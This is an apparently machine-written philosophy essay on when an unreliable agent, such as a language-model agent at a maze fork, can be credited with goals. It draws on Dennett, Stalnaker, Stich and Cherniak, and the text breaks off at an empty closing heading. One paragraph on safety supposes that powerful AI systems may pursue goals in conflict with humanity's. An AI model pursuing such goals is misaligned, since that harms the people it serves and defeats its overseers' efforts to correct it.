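# When an unreliable system can be said to have goals

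## What it means to say that a system has a goal

People often explain behaviour by goals. A commuter runs because she wants to catch a train, and a cat waits at a mousehole because it wants the mouse. A *goal ascription* is a claim that a person, an animal or a machine has a certain goal, made to explain or predict what it does. Such explanations seem to assume that whoever has the goal can work out passably well how to reach it, an ability that philosophers call *means-end reasoning*. People now ascribe goals to some systems that have this ability only patchily, including AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer. These systems often take sensible steps towards an outcome and then take one that makes no sense if that outcome is the goal.

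Suppose that someone puts a software agent in a maze and instructs it to reach the exit. The corridor forks. The exit is on the left, and the right branch is a dead end. Over many attempts the agent turns left eight times in ten and right the other two. The left turns suggest that it has the goal of reaching the exit, since a coin would send it left only half the time. The right turns need an explanation, and there are at least four:

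- It has another goal. Perhaps it is exploring the maze, and the left turns suited that purpose too.
- It has a false belief. It wants the exit and takes the exit to be on the right, because it misread a sign, say.
- It planned badly. It wants the exit and has every fact it needs, but it works out the wrong route from them.
- It slipped. It wants the exit and had settled on turning left, and it turned right all the same.

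If an agent doesn't try to reach the exit, that counts against the claim that it wants to only when another goal explains the failure. In the other cases, the agent wants to reach the exit throughout but fails to act on that want.

People draw these distinctions readily when they watch others fail. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers animations of an agent crossing a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once, so an agent that does not plan ahead can lock itself out permanently. In one animation, the agent heads for the red gem and uses a key on the first door when it should have collected two other keys first. It then gets stuck at the second door. The volunteers identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew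 the agent could no longer reach it. In another experiment, an agent trying to spell a word with lettered blocks stacked them to read "paer". Volunteers identified "pear" as the goal once all four letters were in the stack.

Alanqary and colleagues distinguished slips from bad plans by how long the error lasted. Someone who takes one step out of the front door and turns back for the keys has probably slipped, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably never thought about them. The volunteers had an advantage that the fork does not offer, because they chose from three gems or five words and could assume that the agent was after one of them. They only had to identify the agent's goal, which is easier than establishing that it has one at all.

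### Why the question matters

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have beliefs, desires and intentions, and give three reasons why the answer matters.

One reason to ask whether a system has goals is to explain its behavior. People make sense of one another mainly through beliefs and desires, and it is worth knowing whether these also help explain what AI systems do or are only an elaborate metaphor. The difference affects what an observer can predict. Someone who knows only that an agent in a maze turns left eight times in ten cannot predict what it will do if a wall blocks the left branch, but someone who knows that it wants to reach the exit would expect it to look for another route.

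Whether a system has goals may also bear on its moral status. On some theories of well-being, things go badly for someone when their desires go unsatisfied. If such a theory is right, an agent that never reached the exit may have lost something, but only if it wanted to get there. Goldstein and Levinstein add that desire may not be enough without consciousness.

Their remaining reason is safety. Many researchers worry that powerful AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with humanity's, and much of that discussion assumes that the systems will have goals and some view of how to achieve them. It matters in practice which explanation of a wrong turn is correct, because better reasoning corrects an agent that planned badly but makes an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

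### Runs, policies and reward functions

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from instruction to finish. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action in each situation. At the fork, the agent's policy is to go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. A policy describes what a system does without explaining why.

A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. Researchers use it as a formal stand-in for a goal. Alanqary and colleagues, for instance, compared their volunteers with a standard model in which every step costs the agent one point and the run ends at the goal, so that shorter routes score higher. The agent in that model follows what researchers call a Boltzmann policy:

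π(a | s) ∝ exp(α[R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)])

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, R is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation that results, and V(s′) is the reward the agent can expect from s′ onward. The number α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent chooses at random when α = 0 and almost never errs when α is large.

Suppose the exit from the fork is three steps away by the left branch. An agent that steps right has to step back and then walk the same three steps, which makes five. Going left is therefore worth −3 points and going right −5. If α is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, the formula gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so the agent goes left eight times in ten.

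The formula treats every wrong turn as a slip, an assumption that gave the wrong answer in the gem experiment. When the agent wasted its key, the model's probability for the red gem fell and its probability for the yellow gem rose, since yellow was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. The volunteers drew the opposite conclusion. Alanqary and colleagues did better with a model of an agent that plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again, with an occasional random slip. This model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the volunteers' judgments across all 16 maze animations. The slip-only model did slightly better on the animations that contained nothing worse than slips.

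*Language-model agents* make these questions pressing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs act on files, websites or other systems. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break an objective into subgoals, write code across several files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. The choice of words usually involves chance, so the same agent may act differently on two runs with the same instruction. Small changes of wording can also alter its behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious obstacle to ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The fork example is close to what researchers test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of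 Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that must reach a goal square on a grid with obstacles.

### Stalnaker's definition of desire

Philosophers usually discuss goals under the heading of desire. Some define desire by pleasure, others by what seems good or by what holds a person's attention. The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), defines it by action. In Robert Stalnaker's version, from *Inquiry* (1984), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief, together with one's other beliefs, were true.

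The definition includes beliefs because without them, any disposition to produce an outcome would count as a desire for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a woman with a stutter would then desire to stutter. Likewise, an agent that turned left in every maze, wherever the exit was, would count as wanting the exit in a maze where turning left led to it.

On Stalnaker's account, we can still ascribe a goal to an agent whose beliefs are false. If an agent wants to reach the exit and wrongly believes it is on the right, we should expect the agent to turn right, because doing so would take it to the exit if the belief were true.

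The problem of the unreliable system begins with errors that don't come from false beliefs, such as bad planning and slips. An agent that wants to reach the exit can have a correct map and no false beliefs about the maze, and still turn right by mistake. In a world where its beliefs are true, the right branch is a dead end, so turning right does nothing to help it reach the exit. Given its desire and beliefs, the agent should turn left, and the definition has no clause that excuses it when it does not.

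On Michael Smith's version of the action-based theory, the bad planner can still want to reach the exit if we assume that it drew the wrong conclusion from the map and came to believe that the right-hand branch leads there. On that version, a desire disposes an agent to do whatever it *believes* will probably bring about the desired thing. The same assumption doesn't help on Stalnaker's version, because the agent then believes both the map and a conclusion that contradicts it. There is no possible world in which all its beliefs are true, so the definition cannot be applied.

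Stalnaker's wider theory leaves even less room for bad planning. It identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality* that, as a result, anyone who believes something also believes everything it entails. There would be only one mathematical truth, and everyone would know it. An agent that believed the map would already believe that the exit is on the left. But much of planning is working out what follows from one's beliefs, and an agent that never has to do this cannot do it badly. Stanley calls the result "shockingly at odds with common sense" and is not persuaded by Stalnaker's long efforts to deal with it.

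A defender of Stalnaker can reply that a disposition need not show itself every time. A runner who does a six-minute mile has bad days, and an agent that turns left eight times in ten still tends to turn left. This is a good reply for a single fork, but it weakens as the route gets longer. Suppose the route to the exit has ten forks, one wrong turn ends the run, and the agent has an independent 0.8 chance of choosing correctly at each fork. It then reaches the exit in about 11 per cent of its runs. The agent tends to choose correctly at each fork but tends not to reach the exit, and the definition does not specify which tendency counts. The reply also does not help with an agent that misreads one kind of map every time, because that agent is reliably disposed to go the wrong way at the forks where it uses such a map.

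Other philosophers tie desire less closely to success. For Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, much as the function of a heart is to pump blood. Things often fail to perform their functions, so an agent might turn left only two times in ten and still want the exit. The observer then has to know where the function came from. In animals it comes from evolution, and in a language model the obvious candidate is training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy such theories, at least for a model's internal representations.

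### Two views of what a goal is

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of fact makes it true that a system has a goal. *Representationalism* is the view that having beliefs and goals requires internal states that represent things and play the right causal role. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, took these states to be sentences in an inner language of thought. For a representationalist, the agent at the fork wants the exit only if something inside it stands for the exit and helps steer its turns. A wrong turn is then evidence against its having that goal, but sometimes only weak evidence, since the right internal state may be present on a run where something else interferes.

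This tolerance has limits. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a representation can count as a belief or a desire if it does not guide behaviour in a stable way. They still expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for their opponents, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, have begun to look for internal states that encode a model's next subgoal while it writes code.

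The opposing view, *interpretationism*, holds that a system's internal workings matter only through their effects on its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the appeal of looking at behaviour with the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the system need not be conscious or intelligent, so very simple creatures may qualify.

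Errors are a bigger problem for interpretationists than for representationalists. On the interpretationist view, an agent has a goal if the goal explains what the agent does, so every turn the goal fails to explain directly weakens the case that the agent has it. An error can also often be explained in more than one way. "It wants the exit and slips one time in five" and "it usually wants the exit, but one time in five it wants to look at the dead end" predict the same turns at the fork. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the two most prominent interpretationists, both accept that incompatible interpretations can fit all of a system's behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact of the matter about which is correct.

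## Dennett's argument that goals are whatever makes behaviour predictable

Dennett, an interpretationist, tied goals to what an observer can predict. He denied that this makes goals exist only in the observer's mind, because he held that whether the predictions succeed is a matter of fact. His treatment of error changed as he developed this view. In 1971 he took a system's mistakes mainly as a reason to stop ascribing beliefs and goals to it and to predict it some other way. By 1991 he thought such an ascription could still be useful despite some mistakes.

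### Three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer, which he calls stances.

The *physical stance* predicts behaviour from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, an opponent could trace the effects of every input through the circuits until the computer printed a move. That would be a hopeless amount of work, so people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that the computer will not answer when it is unplugged.

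The *design stance* ignores physics and assumes that a thing will do what it was built, or shaped by natural selection, to do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell at a glance when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. The prediction holds only while the clock works as designed, and predicting what it would do when full of liquid helium requires physics. An opponent who knew the chess computer's program could take the design stance by working through its instructions by hand.

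By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their own programmers to predict from the design. An opponent could still predict the computer's move by working out the best one, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning. This is the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, and its predictions fail if either assumption is wrong. Going from physics to design, and then from design to beliefs and desires, saves the observer an enormous amount of calculation at each step but adds an assumption that could be wrong.

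### The steps of the strategy

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes the strategy in steps. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer works out which desires it ought to have on the same grounds, and then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of its beliefs.

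"Ought" here refers to what a rational agent in that position would believe and want, not to moral duty. For beliefs, the rule is to ascribe every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room can see who is wearing spectacles, but few know the ratio of spectacles to trousers, because few care. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes are the best means to them.

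In an example from Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes. The same reasoning predicts that the agent at the fork will turn left. Its instruction is to reach the exit and its map shows the exit on the left, so it ought to want to reach the exit and believe that the left branch leads there. The prediction is correct in eight runs out of ten, but the same reasoning can't be used to predict which two will be the exceptions.

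The strategy often narrows the options without picking one. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and an opponent who can ignore the rest has learned a great deal. In other cases the strategy gives surprisingly specific predictions. Dennett imagines a Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone dear to her, who is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. To predict this from physics, an observer would need to know the state of every vehicle on the route.

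### "In the fullest sense of the word a believer"

Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This goes much further than using the strategy to make predictions, which most people would accept. He requires the behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable", so the predictions must mostly come true and there must be a lot of them. The same applies to desires. On his view, an agent has the goal of reaching the exit if that goal is part of the interpretation that best predicts what the agent does, and there is nothing more to having the goal.

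Many readers take Dennett's intentional stance to be a useful fiction. On this reading, people say a thermostat wants a warm room because saying so is convenient, without committing themselves to the view that it really wants anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the stance a pragmatic strategy "without any metaphysical implication", and they want independent evidence before anyone credits an AI system with real beliefs or intentions. Dennett's 1971 paper gives this reading some support. He writes there that his definition does not say the systems it covers really have beliefs and desires, and that the choice of a stance is pragmatic.

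In his 1981 paper, Dennett separates adopting the intentional stance from succeeding with it. Anyone can try the stance on anything, so Freire and colleagues are right that adopting it implies nothing about the system. But whether the predictions come true does not depend on the observer's wishes, and for Dennett, that success makes something a believer.

The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected to this by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance for people, just as an engineer does not need it for a thermostat. It would seem to follow that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who cannot make such predictions.

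Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact motion of each finger as a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a real pattern. They would miss it if they didn't see that countless other motions, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs depend on the observer's ignorance, because the interchangeability of those movements is as much a fact as the movements themselves. It leaves open how much of a pattern a system must show before it has beliefs, and Dennett's other examples make that question awkward.

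Dennett calls his view a mild realism. He holds that when people deceive themselves or seem to have contradictory beliefs, there need not be a single correct interpretation, but whether the strategy breaks down in a given case is a matter of fact. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, likewise describes Dennett's later work on patterns as an attempt to vindicate belief and desire within science. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks much of Dennett's account is close to the truth but would remove its instrumentalism, the idea that talk of beliefs is only a tool for prediction.

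List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further towards realism. For Dennett, being an agent just means having behaviour that can be explained by attributing goals. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, so he treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency instead. Physicists reason similarly when they conclude that gravity exists because it explains so much. Some critics object that an AI system is really just an algorithm. List replies that a person can also be correctly described as a mass of electrochemical signals, and it can still be true that she voted for a party because she liked its policies.

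The two versions treat an unreliable agent differently. If having a goal consists in being predictable, an agent that becomes harder to predict has less of a goal, or at some point none. On List's version, predictability is only evidence of a goal, so the agent may want the exit as much as ever while observers have weaker grounds for saying so. An agent can therefore err more on his version and still have a goal, but he needs to explain what predictability is evidence of. He says that beliefs represent how things are and desires represent a state to bring about, which takes him a good way towards representationalism.

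### Where rationality comes in

The strategy works only with a *rationality assumption*, the premise that a system mostly does what its beliefs and goals make sensible. Dennett explains why in his 1971 paper, using the example of a mouse. Suppose an observer ascribes to the mouse the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and that, if there is, the mouse had better not go left. The observer can't predict from these beliefs what the mouse will do unless the mouse can combine them. Ascribing beliefs to a system has no predictive power if the observer can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid given those beliefs.

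*True Believers* states how much rationality an observer should assume. The observer starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, meaning that it believes everything its beliefs imply and never believes a contradiction, and then "revises downward as circumstances dictate". In practice this is a weaker assumption than it seems, because Dennett cares only whether the system can reach the few implications that matter to what it is doing now. An agent at a fork has to work out which branch leads to the exit, but not everything else that follows from its beliefs. Dennett's account therefore avoids the absurd result of Stalnaker's theory, on which everyone knows all of mathematics.

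The argument then depends on how far the assumption of rationality can be revised downward, which Dennett does not settle in the paper. He writes that irrationality raises "particularly knotty problems of interpretation", but sets them aside and refers the reader to his own work and that of the philosopher Christopher Cherniak.

In the 1971 paper, Dennett says that when a prediction fails, people first revise the beliefs (he must not have heard) or goals they attributed to the person, and question his rationality only when that does not help. He then imagines a creature that follows an elementary rule of logic on some subjects and ignores it on others. An observer can replace the general rule with a separate one for each subject where the creature gets it right. As failures accumulate, the observer needs more of these special rules, and predicting the creature from its beliefs becomes more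 cumbersome. Eventually the observer is predicting it from a list of its habits, which is the design stance. Dennett compares this with an asylum attendant who manages a patient by exploiting his habit of resisting every suggestion, without reasoning with him.

Dennett allows that a system can have beliefs despite some errors. People still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. They also say that a duckling "believes" the first moving thing it sees and follows is its mother, though they put the word in quotation marks because the duckling's behaviour adapts so little. But Dennett argues that the definition of belief does not include a permitted level of error. He imagines a large population of poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither player notices. Nobody would say that they are playing a different game whose rules permit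 three illegal moves, because they are playing chess and making mistakes.

The analogy shows that an error rate is not part of an agent's goal. An agent that turns right one time in five does not want to reach the exit only four times in five. But the analogy does not show when an observer should stop calling the players bad at chess and say that they are not playing chess. An observer could normally settle that by checking the rulebook and asking the players. The agent at the fork has no rulebook, and relying on what it says raises a further problem. People usually treat a speaker as the authority on what he believes. When someone contradicts himself, Dennett says, they must either overrule his words to keep him rational or accept the words and credit him with irrational beliefs, and neither choice is stable. An observer faces the same choice when a language-model agent writes that the exit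 is on the left and then turns right.

Dennett justifies starting from the assumption of perfect rationality by appealing to natural selection, which over the long run favours animals that respond sensibly to common events. An explorer on a distant planet could ascribe beliefs and desires to its inhabitants on that basis alone, however strange they looked. Training gives language-model agents a comparable history, but it justifies the assumption only for the kinds of situation in which training rewarded them. In other situations, the only support for the assumption is that past predictions based on it came true.

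### Patterns that contain errors

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, addresses error using six rectangles of 900 printed dots each. A program printed ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on along each row to produce five black bars, but random noise spoiled a proportion of the dots. With 1 per cent noise the bars are almost perfect. With 25 per cent they are ragged but obvious, and with 50 per cent only a grey blur remains. Dennett asks in which rectangles the pattern of bars is really there.

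Dennett bases his test for whether a pattern is real on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Someone can send a friend a rectangle of 900 dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). If the dots form a pattern, a shorter message is enough, such as "bars ten dots wide, except at dots 57, 88 and so on". A pattern is real if some description of the data, including the exceptions, is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

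Information theory gives the price of the exceptions. If a proportion p of the dots is wrong, the most efficient code needs on average about

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot to record which ones. For 900 dots that comes to about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 730 at 25 per cent and the full 900 at 50 per cent, where the pattern has stopped saving anything. The bars fade gradually as the noise rises, and no particular error rate short of pure chance abolishes them.

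The same calculation applies to the agent in the maze. A list of its turns on 1,000 runs takes 1,000 bits. "It wants the exit and errs one time in five" reduces this to about 722, plus a few for the sentence itself, so there is a real pattern in the turns despite 200 errors. If the exit is always on the left, though, "it turns left four times in five" saves just as much without mentioning a goal. Mentioning the goal has an advantage over this simpler description when the exit's position varies. If the exit is on the left in half of the mazes and on the right in the other half, the list of turns looks like a series of coin tosses, and describing how often the agent turns left doesn't shorten it. The sentence about the exit still saves about 278 bits for anyone who knows where the exits were. Other researchers have since built a formal measure of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea.

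Dennett next supposes that two people, Jones and Brown, bet on dots still to come. Jones predicts plain bars and expects to be wrong about one time in three. Brown has found some order in what Jones takes for noise, and with a much more complicated rule he is wrong only one time in twenty. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his rule is quick to use, so he places more bets and is getting just as rich. Dennett holds that both patterns are real, and that the choice between a simple description with many errors and a complicated one with few depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation the observer can do.

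This helps an observer decide whether the agent's wrong turns are slips or come from curiosity about the dead end. If the wrong turns are random, the two explanations do equally well. If they happen mostly in mazes the agent has not seen before, curiosity predicts that pattern and slips do not, which justifies the longer explanation.

Dennett believes that rival interpretations of a person can remain equally successful indefinitely. In his example, Jones and Brown give accounts of a woman called Ella's beliefs and desires that agree in outline but differ in detail. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can put it down to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. Provided that each is right about equally often when they disagree, with no pattern to who is right, Dennett sees no deeper fact that would make one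 account the true one. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature, whereas Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do.

Dennett thinks some interpretations are wrong, such as one that works only if we suppose Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. In *True Believers* he calls the danger of radically different interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings, because people do so many things that two unrelated accounts could hardly both fit them all. The danger is greater for a system that does little, or that an observer has seen on only a few runs.

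*Real Patterns* also addresses whether a goal has to exist in pure form behind the errors. On Dennett's account of Fodor, the pattern in behaviour is real only if an orderly process in the brain produces it and noise then spoils the result, as happened with the bars. Dennett used a further set of rectangles to show another possibility. He scattered black dots thickly around five positions and thinly between them, then ran a simple contrast enhancer that repeatedly gave small groups of neighbouring dots the colour of their majority. This produced sharp-looking bars, although no earlier stage had contained any. An agent's orderly pursuit of an exit might likewise be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which represents the exit. The example shows only that this can happen, and finding out whether it does in a given system requires looking inside that system.

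McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that the test does not separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any data set can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and scientists take very different splits seriously. Sea-height measurements show a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, caused by the earth's rotation. They also show that the sea is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the earth's mass is uneven. Oceanographers studying either pattern treat the other as noise. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

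McAllister's examples are easier to reconcile than rival goals. The bulge and the unevenness have separate causes and combine in the same sea, so an observer can accept both, whereas Jones and Brown cannot both be right about what Ella will do. An observer can also still rank ascriptions by how much they predict for their length, however the word "real" is used. But if McAllister is right that there is a real pattern in everything, showing that goal talk picks out a real pattern does very little to show that a system has goals.

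### Thermostats and lightning

Dennett exposes his account to this problem by listing the things on which the strategy works. The strategy treats clams as keeping their shells shut until something convinces them that the danger has passed, some varieties of apple tree as cautious about concluding that it is spring, and a thermostat as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. It also applies to lightning, and even allows lightning to make mistakes. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and that making another path more obvious to the lightning would protect a water pump.

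Dennett can immediately rule out some things, such as a lectern, because attributing beliefs and desires to them predicts nothing new. A lectern's behaviour fits the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, but everyone already knew that it would not move and chose the belief and desire to suit. The strategy therefore gives no reason to call the lectern a believer. This argument does not rule out lightning, since the electrician used his story about it to decide where to put a conductor.

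Dennett argues that a thermostat has at most half a dozen beliefs, and that even calling these beliefs about heat goes too far, because nothing in the device is specific to heat. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism would control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. An observer can properly ascribe to it only the belief that something or other is too high or too low. Engineers could give it an eye that can spot shivering people, ears, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would make it harder to imagine the device controlling anything except the heating of a room, and so more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and about that room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" in the passage from thermostat to person, and considers the difference very great but one of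 degree.

Treating goals as a matter of degree explains well why "it wants the room to be warm" is an exaggeration when said of a thermostat. It works less well as an account of which things have goals at all, because even the original thermostat still has them to a minimal degree. Lightning has no inner workings that engineers could enrich, and saying that it wants very little will not satisfy someone who thinks it plainly wants nothing.

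Dennett's own work suggests a better answer, which is to compare the description in terms of beliefs and desires with a short description of the mechanism. In 1971 he recommended the intentional stance where prediction from design or physics is impractical. The test in *Real Patterns* leaves out that comparison and requires only that a description be shorter than a complete list of the data, which is easy to satisfy. "It closes the switch when the temperature falls below the setting" is as short as "it wants the room at twenty degrees" and predicts the same switching. A few words about electrical resistance likewise predict lightning as well as talk of its goals does. Beliefs and desires add nothing in these two cases. They add a great deal with Mrs Gardner's guests, because no short description of mechanisms covers the car, the wine shop and the boss. Clever Martians are not a problem for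 this answer, because it compares descriptions rather than observers.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a similar requirement called a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, and what unites these movements is that it wants food, not that a single mechanism explains them all, whereas a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. On this view, lightning and thermostats have no goals, and an agent in a maze has the goal of reaching the exit only if it does enough different things to get there.

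The thermostat also shows that predictions can be reliable without being voluminous, because it almost never errs but does very little that needs predicting. An observer who knows a coding agent's task can predict many of its actions but will get a good number wrong. Dennett asks for predictions that are both reliable and voluminous, but doesn't say how to weigh one quality against the other. One way is to count the bits of information an observer saves by knowing the goal. An agent that makes 10,000 two-way choices in varied circumstances, a fifth of them wrong, saves its observer nearly 2,800 bits, while a flawless one that makes only 100 saves at most 100. By this measure, an agent can make many errors and still be said to have a goal if its behaviour is varied enough. But the measure treats all errors alike. An agent that finds its way past nine forks and then, on every run, stops one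 step short of the exit would score very well, yet an observer would have good reason to doubt that it wanted to get out.

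## How much irrationality a goal ascription can tolerate

Dennett's observer starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational and revises downward. Stich objects that people are far from perfectly rational. They miss what follows from their beliefs, contradict themselves and want things that are bad for them, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs or desires. Perfect rationality therefore can't be a condition of having a goal, though a system might still have to meet some lower standard.

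### The boy at the lemonade stand

In one of Stich's examples, a boy selling lemonade gives a customer two cents too little in change. Stich says the customer would first think that the boy isn't yet good at sums. If people questioned someone's rationality only as a last resort, as Dennett held, the customer would first suspect that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is cheating. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may likewise have made a mistake in a hand calculation, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. We can explain his error by such faults in his reasoning without changing the goal we ascribe to him. An observer who ascribed beliefs and desires only to ideally rational systems could not explain it this way.

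Stich makes a similar point about desires, which Dennett's observer ascribes according to what a system ought to want. Smith knows that a taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar and eats it anyway. Brown dislikes hot weather, but he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. Smith ought not to want the chocolate, and there is no obvious reason Brown ought to want the spider, but these desires explain what they do. Foolish goals are less of a problem for an observer than bad reasoning. Smith is competent at getting chocolate, so anyone who knows he wants it can predict that he will buy it.

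According to Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (2006), Dennett replied in his essay *Making Sense of Ourselves* that if the boy simply miscalculated, nobody should expect to find beliefs and desires that make the mistake rational. Dennett had gone further in earlier work, writing of people who contradict themselves that "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse".

Suppose the boy charges ten cents for lemonade and gives 13 cents in change from a quarter. He hands the coins over in good faith, so he seems to believe that 13 cents is right. But he also knows what a quarter is worth and what he charges, and he would say 15 if someone asked him to do the sum again slowly. There may also be no fact, then, about which amount he believed was right as he counted out the coins.

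Stich sees nothing incoherent in saying that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. The two positions are closer than they look, since "he miscalculated" doesn't specify what the man believed in the middle of the sum. For the boy who gave the wrong change, only the belief about the change is in doubt. He was trying to give the right change, and his other sales are evidence of that. A goal ascription can therefore survive an error that can't be clearly described in terms of belief, provided that enough sensible behaviour surrounds it to show what the person was trying to do.

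Jago accepts Dennett's reply for slips but not for errors that come from limited time or memory. A chess player may miss a winning series of moves because he can look only a few moves ahead. He can explain the mistake himself by saying that he would have found the moves with more time. Dennett's strategy would predict that he finds them every time. To predict his moves more accurately, an observer has to know how his reasoning is limited.

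### Cherniak's minimum

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires. He rejects both a standard that requires no rationality and one that requires perfect rationality, and concludes that the right standard lies between them.

His example of a theory that requires no rationality holds that people believe whatever statements they would assent to. On this theory, a man could believe that his house is on fire, want to live, and stay in his armchair, and he could fail to act on all his other beliefs too. An observer who knew all the man's beliefs and desires would have no reason to expect one action more than another, and nothing the man did could show that the observer had ascribed the wrong ones.

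Yet people do predict one another from their beliefs and desires. In a story that Cherniak borrows from Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run to the hiding place. The trick works only because she wants to save the photograph and acts on that desire.

The opposite standard requires an agent to take every action that, according to its own beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. Cherniak calls these actions *apparently appropriate*. The standard allows for false beliefs, but it excludes anyone who is ever forgetful or careless, as Holmes's opponent surely was at times. A deeper difficulty is that finding the appropriate action can take more reasoning than any finite creature can do. When Cherniak was writing, many people who accepted the axioms of arithmetic had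 wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from them, and still could not tell. A creature that met the standard would find most of mathematics trivial, and even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy could not meet it. A finite creature would also be foolish to try, because the effort would take time from more urgent things, such as survival.

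Cherniak concludes that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given that set. To do that, it must also draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs. Suppose a woman who wants to live believes that she is standing below a dam, that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that she would drown if it broke. If she never concludes that the dam will break, her beliefs can't lead her to flee. If she never drew any useful conclusion from any of her supposed beliefs, they would make no difference to what she did, and Cherniak would say that she did not have them.

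Cherniak accepts that people sometimes forget to draw even an obvious conclusion that they plainly need, so a single failure doesn't rule out ascribing goals. But some of the conclusions an agent draws must be useful. Someone who believes "it is raining" and infers only "it is raining and it is raining" makes no logical mistake but still doesn't meet Cherniak's standard. Cherniak also requires an agent to remove some, though not necessarily all, of the contradictions among its beliefs. Otherwise, whichever belief an observer relied on, the agent might also hold the opposite belief and act on that instead.

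### Why an agent must also avoid bad actions

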